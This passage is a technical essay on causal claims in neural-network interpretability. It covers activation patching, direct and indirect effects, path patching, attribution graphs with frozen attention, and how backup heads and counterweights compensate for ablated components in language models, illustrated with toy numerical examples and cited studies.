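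Mackie usually requires that Y was absent before saying that A caused P on a particular occasion, but he allows an exception, which he illustrates with a cricket match. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured. His team loses his batting, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost them the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary because it caused both. A network could have the same structure. If an earlier component D switches on both A and B in an OR circuit, ablating D breaks the behaviour, while ablating A or B alone does not. An experimenter who ablated one component at a time would therefore find D but miss A and B.

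Mackie also points out that we ask causal questions against an assumed background, which he calls the causal field. "What causes influenza?" may mean "what distinguishes people who catch it from everyone else?" or "why do only some people exposed to the virus fall ill?" In activation patching, this background includes whatever the two prompts share.

Anderson and Sternberg's distinction between permissive and instructive causes shows why this matters. A car won't run without petrol, but a full tank makes it no faster than a half-full one, so petrol is a permissive cause. The accelerator is instructive because it controls the speed. Removing either stops the car. A component that supplies the same vector for every sentence is permissive, like petrol. Zeroing it may ruin the answer, but patching its output between matched sentences will have no effect, because that output is the same in both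 runs.

### Dependence does not always carry along a chain

The answer can depend on B, and B can depend on A, without the answer depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

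For a numerical example, suppose the margin is 2 − 3A + 3B, and B copies the value of A. With A = 1, B is also 1 and the margin is 2. Ablating B alone lowers the margin to −1, so the right answer depends on B. Ablating A also switches B off, and the margin is 2 again, because A lowers the margin by 3 but also activates B, which raises it by 3.

Mueller cites conditions from the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence is transitive, meaning that if B depends on A and an outcome depends on B, then the outcome depends on A. One set requires that A can bring about every value of B, and that every causal path from A to the outcome passes through B. Neurons and attention heads will seldom meet these conditions, because many components influence B at once and information can usually reach the outcome without passing through B.

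In his language-model example, Pythia 70M, a model with 70 million parameters, continues the list "1, 2, 3" with "4". Marks and colleagues had already published a circuit for this behaviour, built from features (directions in activation space that respond to recognisable patterns). The circuit included a succession feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. The search had kept only features with a large enough effect on the model's final answer.

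Mueller ran the same search again with the activation of the succession feature as the outcome. This time he found a chain of earlier features leading up to it, which responded to particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. The list was also longer and included less helpful entries, such as features for numbered citations. He interpreted the features by hand, and he calls the case an anecdote. The earlier features may have had small effects on the answer rather than none, so this example is weaker than the boulder case. Still, if ablating an early feature doesn't change the margin, a researcher can't conclude that the feature plays no part in producing something the margin depends on.

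### Does necessity require more than an intervention?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They use Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which the lowest rung covers association (whether two things occur together), the middle rung covers intervention (what happens when someone changes one of them), and the top rung covers counterfactuals (whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different). They place activation patching on the middle rung. In their view, it shows that changing a component is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour on average, which makes the component a means of control. They place claims that the component is necessary on the top rung.

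Rewritten for the margin m and a head's output h, the experiment establishes the first of these statements, while the claim of necessity requires the second:

average of m under do(h = a) ≠ average of m in the undisturbed runs

m under do(h = a) ≠ m in the undisturbed run, for one particular prompt

Joshi and colleagues say that establishing the second takes three steps. In their example, a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". We have to infer the hidden background factors behind the original answer, then change the activations, then work out the new answer with those factors held fixed. They say that standard patching performs only the middle step.

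The first step is hard for a patient, because unobserved causes may have contributed to the recovery. A single forward pass has no unobserved causes to infer, because the prompt and the weights determine every activation. Rerunning the model exactly therefore holds the background fixed, and ablating head 9.9 on one sentence gives the comparison in the second statement. Mueller, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual as open. It seems to do so whenever the computation is deterministic and the counterfactual is about the vector that the experimenter replaced.

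The objection holds for averages. If an ablation lowers the average margin from 3 to 2, every sentence may have lost one point without any answer changing. Or one sentence in five may have lost five points and switched to the wrong name while the others stayed the same. The head was necessary for some answers only in the second case. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting results for individual sentences, which they have to compute anyway.

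It is harder to determine what text a model would have generated without a head, because models often choose each token at random according to its probability. The experimenter has to reuse the same random draws with and without the head. Even then, two sampling procedures with identical probabilities may turn the same draw into different tokens after the ablation. Measuring the margin avoids this problem.

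The objection is strongest when the claim is about a concept. The code determines what happens when 768 numbers are set to zero, but not what would happen if the model "had not known who received the drink", because no line of code defines that state. Working that out requires a hypothesis about how the concept corresponds to the numbers, and several such hypotheses may fit the same experiments. Ruling out other circuits that could explain the behaviour is a separate task.

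Exact reruns don't get rid of overdetermination either. In the OR circuit, they would correctly show that the answer on this sentence does not depend on A and does not depend on B, but someone who stopped there would miss how the circuit works.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their findings by having language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Counting reruns on single prompts as counterfactual evidence would close some of these gaps but not others, such as those in papers that describe one working circuit as "the" circuit.

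### Wording the claims

A claim of either kind should name the set of inputs, the replacement value, the metric and the background, including what the other components were free to do. With invented figures, a claim of necessity for the running example could read:

In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were jointly necessary for preferring the right name in 30 percent of 1,000 sentences from 15 templates. In these sentences, the margin in favor of the right name was positive in the clean run but became negative when the heads' outputs at the last position were replaced with their averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. All later components were recomputed after the replacement.

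A claim of sufficiency, again with invented figures, could read:

In GPT-2 small, the four S-inhibition heads were jointly sufficient to restore the right name in 70 percent of 1,000 sentence pairs that differed only in which person gave the drink. In those pairs, the margin was negative in the corrupted run and became positive when the heads' outputs at the last position were replaced with their values from the clean run. Everything upstream of the heads kept its corrupted values, and all later components were recomputed.

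## What is learned by holding the rest of the network fixed?

To test either of the claims above, an experimenter changes a few heads and recomputes everything after them. This measures a total effect, which combines what the heads themselves add to the margin with what they cause later components to add. To separate the two, the experimenter has to hold the later components fixed.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

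Take head 9.9 again. Let a be its natural output on a sentence and a′ the replacement value. Let r be the outputs of all later components in the clean run, and r′ the outputs they compute once the head is at a′. Write m(x, y) for the margin with the head held at x and the later components held at y. McGrath and colleagues define three effects, given here with the signs reversed so that a helpful head gets a positive number:

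total effect = m(a, r) − m(a′, r′)

direct effect = m(a, r) − m(a′, r)

indirect effect = m(a, r) − m(a, r′)

To measure the head's direct effect, the experimenter replaces the head's output and freezes every later component at its clean-run output, much as Wang and colleagues froze the other heads. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the head at its clean-run output and sets the later components to the outputs they produced when the head was ablated.

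Suppose the head outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 after ablation, a later component L outputs twice whatever the head outputs, and the margin is 0.5 plus both outputs. The clean margin is then 3.5. Ablating the head also reduces L's output to 0, so the margin falls to 0.5 and the total effect is 3. If the head is ablated but L is held at its clean value of 2, the margin falls only to 2.5, so the direct effect is 1. If the head is kept at 1 and L is set to 0, the margin is 1.5, so the indirect effect is 2, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

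Effects measured separately need not add up to the total effect when components interact. Suppose a neuron N, which the experimenter does not freeze, adds one more point to the margin when active. In one version, N is active only if both the head and L are active. In the other, it is active if at least one of them is.

| | Without N | N requires both (AND) | N requires either (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
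| Clean margin | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Head ablated, L responds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head ablated, L held | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Head natural, L from ablated run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total effect | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect effect | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Direct plus indirect** | **3** | **5** | **3** |

In the AND version, either change alone switches N off, so N's point counts twice. In the OR version, neither change alone switches N off, so its point doesn't count at all. Skipping the last experiment and subtracting the direct effect from the total would give an indirect effect of 2 for AND and 3 for OR, the reverse of the measured values, because the subtraction measures what L contributes when the head is already ablated.

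A transformer's margin behaves like the column without N if the experimenter freezes every later component and also the divisor of the final normalisation. The margin is then a sum with one term per component, and the direct effect reduces to a formula:

direct effect = (a − a′) · w / σ

Here σ is the divisor from the clean run, and w is a fixed vector that the model's final weights determine for the pair "Mary" and "John". The experimenter can therefore compute the direct effect from recordings, without a second run. If the divisor or the MLPs are free to change, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the individual effects may no longer sum to the combined effect.

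### A hybrid of two runs

The direct effect comes from a hybrid run, which takes head 9.9's output from one run but keeps the output that head 10.0 computed when head 9.9 was intact. The direct effect measures how much of the clean margin comes from head 9.9's own contribution to the final sum, rather than from what later components do with that contribution. Usually no sentence would produce this combination of outputs, so the hybrid run doesn't predict what the model would do without head 9.9, which is what the total effect measures. The gap between the two effects is also useful for measuring compensation.

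A direct effect of zero is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues point out that a component can only have a direct effect on the logits if it is at the last token position, because information from any other position has to pass through an attention head. The heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", so their direct effect on the margin is exactly zero, however much they contribute to the answer.

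When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of every head, only a few heads in the final layers had large effects. The S-inhibition heads didn't stand out, even though they write to the last position. The researchers then asked which earlier heads influence the name movers. They ruled out the values because the name movers seemed simply to copy what they attend to. They thought the keys were unlikely to matter much because "Mary" appears too early in the sentence for its key to carry much information about the task. The queries were therefore the most likely route for the influence.

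"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching, which lets a change travel along chosen connections only, to test how earlier heads affect the name movers' queries. It gave one earlier head at a time its output from the sentence with three unrelated names, froze the other heads, and recorded the queries that the name movers would then compute. It then ran the original sentence again with only those queries replaced and let everything after them respond. Patching any of four heads, the S-inhibition heads, considerably lowered the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. The same heads can therefore look unimportant or essential depending on which route the experimenter leaves open.

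Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. One can write its output with a separate copy of the input for each path:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ computes, the experimenter changes only x₃. Ablating f₀ would also change x₁'s contribution. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the effect of changing only x₃ is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

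The researchers applied this to induction, in which a model completes "N" with "athan" because "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds a token marked with the current one and copies it. The researchers tested three parts of this account in a two-layer model without MLPs. For each part, they fed an unrelated text into every path to the induction heads that should be unimportant if the account is right. They scored each part from 0 percent (no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant) to 100 percent (no change in the model's loss on any example).

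The claim that the induction heads take their values straight from the token scored 64.1 percent, the same claim about their queries scored 48.7 percent, and the claim that their keys depend only on the previous-token head scored 53.3 percent. All three together scored 28.2 percent, which is about 72 points short of 100, although the separate shortfalls add up to about 134. Some of this discrepancy would arise even without interactions, because the score uses absolute differences. But testing the paths separately clearly doesn't show how well the whole account does. Allowing some further paths through the first-layer heads, mostly from the same token, raised the combined score to 48.6 percent, so the standard account had left out routes that the model uses.

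### Freezing attention to make influences add up

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic froze parts of a network for another reason. They wanted to diagram how a model reaches its answer on a single prompt. The main nodes of this diagram, which they call an attribution graph, are features, and the number on each edge measures how much one feature contributes directly to another.

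To obtain the features, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs in which only a small share of the features is active at a time. In their 18-layer test model, the substitute reproduced the most likely next token on about half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they studied, they added the remaining error back as a constant so that the altered model gave exactly the original output.

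The attention heads and the normalisation steps still stood in the way of a simple sum. A head's output at one position is

output = A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + A₃v₃ + …

where each v comes from a token's value vector and each A is the proportion of attention on that token. If the proportions may change, a feature can influence the output through both A and v, and the softmax makes its influence through A depend on every other token. With the proportions frozen, only the v's vary, and the output is linear in them. Freezing the divisor does the same for normalisation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which carries the method over to image-generating diffusion models, freezes the divisor but recomputes the average that normalisation subtracts, because subtracting an average is already linear.

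After this, every feature has a simple input:

input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

The weight combines all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that determines whether each feature is active. The edges into a feature, including the error terms, add up exactly to its input, and there is no interaction like that of neuron N to assign to one cause or another.

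This exactness holds only for the substitute on one prompt, and it does not show that the original model computes its answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They measured the divergence by making the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The sizes of the effects diverged most, which the researchers suspect is due to the missing normalisation. With its divisor frozen, the substitute can't scale the stream back down when a change makes it larger.

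### What frozen attention hides

The graphs record what information a head moves, but not why the head attended where it did. Suppose a name mover would raise the margin by 4 points if it attended only to "Mary" and lower it by 4 if it attended only to "John". With equal attention to both, it adds nothing. If an S-inhibition head then changes the query so that attention shifts to 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the name mover adds 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2 points. The graphs leave out the S-inhibition head's role in that increase.

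Removing the S-inhibition head would eliminate all 3.2 points. But if we freeze the proportions at 0.9 and 0.1 and then trace the contributions, "Mary" contributes 3.6 points, "John" contributes −0.4, and the S-inhibition head contributes nothing along this route. These contributions correctly add up to 3.2, but they leave out the S-inhibition head's effect, which is the reason the model chose "Mary".

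Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in real graphs and wrote that it made many of them "essentially useless". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but not to the "Aunt" before it, which makes that "Sally" relevant. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and the tokens after it. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

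A word can also appear to have little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost nothing from "National". They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads attend. Changing its features while letting attention respond would test this. But their own perturbation experiments held attention at its original values, so they could confirm edges in the graph but could not test whether "National" acts through attention.

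In general, whatever an experimenter holds fixed cannot appear in the resulting explanation. If a component acts only through a frozen route, its measured effect will be zero, however much the intact model depends on it. A null result from a frozen run therefore rules out an effect only through the routes that were left open.

Freezing attention is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it to trace features in much the same way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists attention routing among the things such results do not cover.

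### Putting attention back into the graphs

Four months after the original paper, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to explain the attention proportions themselves. If each token's stream is a sum of features, one can multiply out the product of query and key that gives a head's score for a pair of tokens:

score = sum over features i and j of (activation of i × activation of j × weight for the pair), plus bias and error terms

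Feature i belongs to the token that is attending and feature j to the token it might attend to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula. The terms add up exactly to the score, but there are many of them, since a hundred active features on each side give 10,000 pairs.

Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoided this growth by extracting features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. However, this makes influences through the MLPs nonlinear. Their new graphs can explain attention better but are less exact about the MLPs, and an edge may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

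On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that retrieve "Sally" appeared to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" only in those heads' attention computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This is much better evidence than the original graph, because the effect passed through the attention computation, which the graph had frozen.

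An even clearer case is that Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the features that led to the answer received input from broadly similar features on "banana", so tracing features alone didn't explain the difference. The answers differed because one set of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set did when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query input of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

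The softmax makes a token's share of attention depend on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, so explaining one score still doesn't fully explain the attention. With two tokens, a score of 5 gets half of the attention if the other token also scores 5, but 98 percent if the other scores 1. A head may therefore attend to "Mary" because something lowered the score of "John". Kamath and colleagues could find such cases by inspecting the other tokens, but had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

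*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the competition between tokens for a head's attention. When a head attends to a token, the method splits the outputs of earlier components into pieces that the head's query and key weights can pick up. It ranks the pieces by their estimated contribution to the token's share of the head's attention, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the full softmax, until that share falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the causes of that attention. Repeating this for each head that the trace reaches gives a graph for the whole prompt.

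Their method improves on *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), which used a linear approximation of attention. For the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. Part of the reduction comes from defining the pieces more narrowly, but Franco, Rohr and colleagues also attribute spurious components in the older graphs to the linear approximation.

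This method also holds the rest of the network fixed. Each removal affects only one head's attention, while earlier components keep their recorded outputs and the rest of the model doesn't rerun. The graph is therefore a chain of local dependences, and as in the example of the boulder and the hiker, the model's answer may not depend on the start of the chain. However, Franco, Rohr and colleagues also ablated some of the pieces in the running model, and this often had a measurable effect on the task.

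Others have replaced the attention layers or retrained the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a sparse substitute for attention layers, much as transcoders substitute for MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that combine both substitutes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and lists the feature pairs behind each attention node. These graphs can show why the substitute attends to a token, but the original model might do so for other reasons. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, which produces a different model that is easier to explain. Compared with ordinary GPT-2, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to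 account for 90 percent of the average edge.

Freezing can also change how many components seem to matter. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get the full effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that, without freezing, heads in later layers begin attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop.

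## Why can a network keep working when an important component is removed?

The three name-mover heads write most of the answer in GPT-2 small, yet the model still tends to prefer the right name when an experimenter removes all three. Part of the reason is plain redundancy. The right name wins whenever the margin is above zero, and many components add to the margin, so the remaining ones may supply enough. But later components may also change their outputs once the heads are gone. Compensation is the part of the loss that this change makes good:

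compensation = direct effect − total effect

In the earlier notation, this is m(a′, r′) − m(a′, r). The first term is the margin after ablation when later components respond, and the second is the margin after ablation when the experimenter holds those components at their clean outputs.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the same difference, measured on the logit of the correct token. In its example, a head adds 0.5 to that logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so compensation is 0.3. The difference can also be negative, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. It is negative for the S-inhibition heads, which act mainly through the name movers.

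### Two toy networks with the same compensation

The size of the compensation doesn't show how it came about. McGrath and colleagues made this point with two toy models, one in which a later component replaces a lost signal and one in which the later component had already been cancelling that signal before it was lost. In the two networks below, which are adapted from theirs, the margin is the sum of two outputs and equals 2 in the clean run.

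In the backup network, A outputs 2, and B outputs 2 if A's output falls below 1 and nothing otherwise. This is preemption, as with Billy's rock. In the counterweight network, A outputs 4, and C always outputs minus half of A's output, which is −2 in the clean run.

| | Backup, A fully removed | Backup, A half removed | Counterweight, A fully removed | Counterweight, A half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
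| Output of A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Margin, later component responds | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin, later component held | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct effect | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Compensation** | **2** | **0** | **2** | **1** |

Removing A completely gives a compensation of 2 in both networks, but only the backup network still works, while the counterweight network loses its whole margin. In the counterweight network, C can only cancel part of what A writes. When A is removed, C cancels less, which makes the damage smaller than A's direct effect but does not replace what A contributed.

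The two cases also need opposite corrections. In the backup network, the total effect of zero understates A's contribution, since A was the only component writing the answer. In the counterweight network, the direct effect of 4 overstates A's contribution, because C was already cancelling half of that effect.

Half removal tells the two apart. The margin falls to 1 in both, but B hasn't responded yet, while C has moved halfway.

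### From backup heads to self-repair

Wang and colleagues found candidates for both mechanisms in 2022. Besides the backup heads, they described two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names as the name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong.

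In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Their relative contributions depended on depth, and when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs. Much of the apparent takeover by other layers is therefore closer to a reduction in suppression.

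Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text rather than narrow tasks, removing one attention head at a time in several models. They found compensation in many later layers, but it was partial and noisy. Compensation for the same head could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's entire direct effect on another.

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from attention heads or MLPs. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect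 on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to small sets of MLP neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. After the ablation, these neurons erased less of it, as C does. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

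It is also unclear why training would produce backups, since nobody removes heads when the model is in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the Chinchilla model, trained without dropout, still showed the Hydra effect. In a weaker version of the idea, McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can work without it.

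Rushing and Nanda favour another possibility, in which each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. An early head that does a job also removes the signal that the job needs doing, so if someone ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. They support this with the finding that the backup heads begin to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, even without ablation. However, the idea doesn't seem to cover every kind of head, since Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

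### Searching for backups

If backups matter only after a loss, one way to find them is to cause the loss first. Gong, Lu and colleagues did this for the name-mover circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). On their sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 2.57, and the three name movers directly contributed 2.52. Zeroing all three lowered the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29.

The combined direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. So the backups account for slightly less than half of the recovery among the heads. The other 133 include the two negative name movers, which probably account for part of the remaining recovery.

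When Gong and colleagues removed the eleven name movers and backups one at a time, the reductions in the margin summed to 0.67. Removing all eleven together reduced it by 1.30, or 1.9 times as much, whereas random sets of the same size showed no such excess. With all eleven removed, about half of the margin remained and the model still chose the right name 71 percent of the time. The name movers and their documented backups are evidently not the only route to the answer.

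A short proof explains why a search of the intact model could miss a backup. Suppose the name movers supply q, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after their removal. A backup has activation b, which is also 1, and the output is

output = q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model, the output is 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor changing b slightly affects it. An irrelevant component n that has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as the backup. Any score computed from these measurements must therefore be the same for both. But once q is 0, ablating the backup lowers the output by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

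Conditional co-ablation uses this difference. It ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, then scores the head by how much its effect has grown:

score = (size of effect after removal) − (size of effect in the intact model)

"Size" here is the squared change in the logits, weighted by each token's probability under the intact model. Calculating it does not require knowing the correct answer.

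Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads by this score and checked where the eight documented backups fell. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, which means that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The best standard attribution score from the intact model, a gradient method, reached 0.665, and simple ablation reached 0.603. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so comparing the model before and after the removal accounts for much of the score's accuracy.

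The result also depends on removing the name movers specifically. The researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Removing each of the 16 closest matches in turn gave an average AUC of only about 0.40.

An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups. The top eight places in the ranking contained four of them, and the top twenty contained about six. The proof covers only scores that consider one component at a time, so it does not show that backups cannot be detected in an intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, which gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing in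 advance what a name mover does.

The evidence from other models is weaker, partly because no one has documented their backups. Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads from each of eight models, then removed ten more heads selected by their method, conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, this damaged the ability to continue repeated sequences more than removing ten random heads did. But the gradient method that had done poorly on GPT-2 small did slightly better on average. The heads it selected caused 6.86 times as much damage as random heads, compared with 6.70 times for conditional co-ablation. The advantage of conditional co-ablation on the name task may therefore not carry over to other circuits.

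### What the freezing test shows

A high rank does not establish that a head actually compensates. To test this, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact run, and measured the further loss:

further loss = (margin with name movers removed) − (margin with name movers removed and the eight heads frozen)

This would equal the compensation defined above if the researchers had frozen every later component, including the normalisation. They froze only eight heads, so it measures how much the margin depends on the response of those heads.

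| How the eight frozen heads were chosen | Further loss of margin | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Output size tracks the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Gradient method, intact model | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads that conditional co-ablation selected clearly provide some of the compensation. But removing either of two other sets of heads reduced the margin more, and one of those sets contained no documented backup heads.

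The toy networks suggest why. With A removed, freezing B at its clean output of 0 lowers the margin from 2 to 0, and freezing C at its clean output of −2 lowers it from 0 to −2. Both freezes lower the margin by a further 2, so the test detects compensation but doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In GPT-2 small, a frozen negative name mover would keep lowering the logit of "Mary" as strongly as if the name movers were still raising it, which would reduce the margin a lot. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.7 was repeatedly selected under another ranking, based on changes in direct contribution, which led to a loss of 1.62. Negative name movers may also explain the losses of 1.97 and 1.36.

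Conditional co-ablation tends to miss counterweight heads. In the backup network, ablating B has an effect of 0 before A is removed and 2 afterward, so the squared effect grows by 4. In the counterweight network, ablating C changes the margin by 2 before the removal and by 0 afterward, so the squared effect shrinks by 4. Ranking components by how much their effects grow therefore places B high and C low, even though both produce the same compensation.

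The documented list is also an imperfect standard. Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and the three name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change the output of these two backups, so freezing them has no effect.

Gong and colleagues therefore treat the freezing test as evidence that a set of heads matters, not as a way to choose the best set. To check whether their heads played the same role as the documented backups, they removed each set along with the name movers and compared the resulting margins. The margins for their set differed from those for the documented set by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random sets and 2.70 for the gradient method's set. Their set therefore matched the documented one better than chance, but not closely.

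### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers have mistaken counterweights for repair. In their view, a component that seems to respond to an ablation was already opposing the removed signal, and the ablation only stops that signal from offsetting it. The toy networks show that a single full removal can't test this, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention.

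Researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons (the core) that accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they took on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the margin.

The dose measures how much of the neuron's normal signal is left. It is 1 at the neuron's natural value, 0 at the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 at its value on the partner. For any substitute value v:

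dose = 2 × (midpoint − v) / (partner value − natural value)

On this scale, a standard ablation can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4, which pushes the model towards "false" much harder than the false statement would. On the false statement, zeroing it gives a dose of +4 and strengthens the correct verdict.

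Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every prompt. For head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, 40 percent of sentence pairs received doses below −1 or above 1. Resampling may leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it, depending on which input the replacement comes from. If compensation depends on the dose, these differences would make it look noisy even if every component followed a fixed rule. This could plausibly explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

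Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement in a correspondingly altered network, and recorded the lost margin. They fitted a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Like C, a direction with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens. The researchers call such directions counterweights. Directions with positive slopes, which they call relays, contribute less as the signal weakens and so add to the damage.

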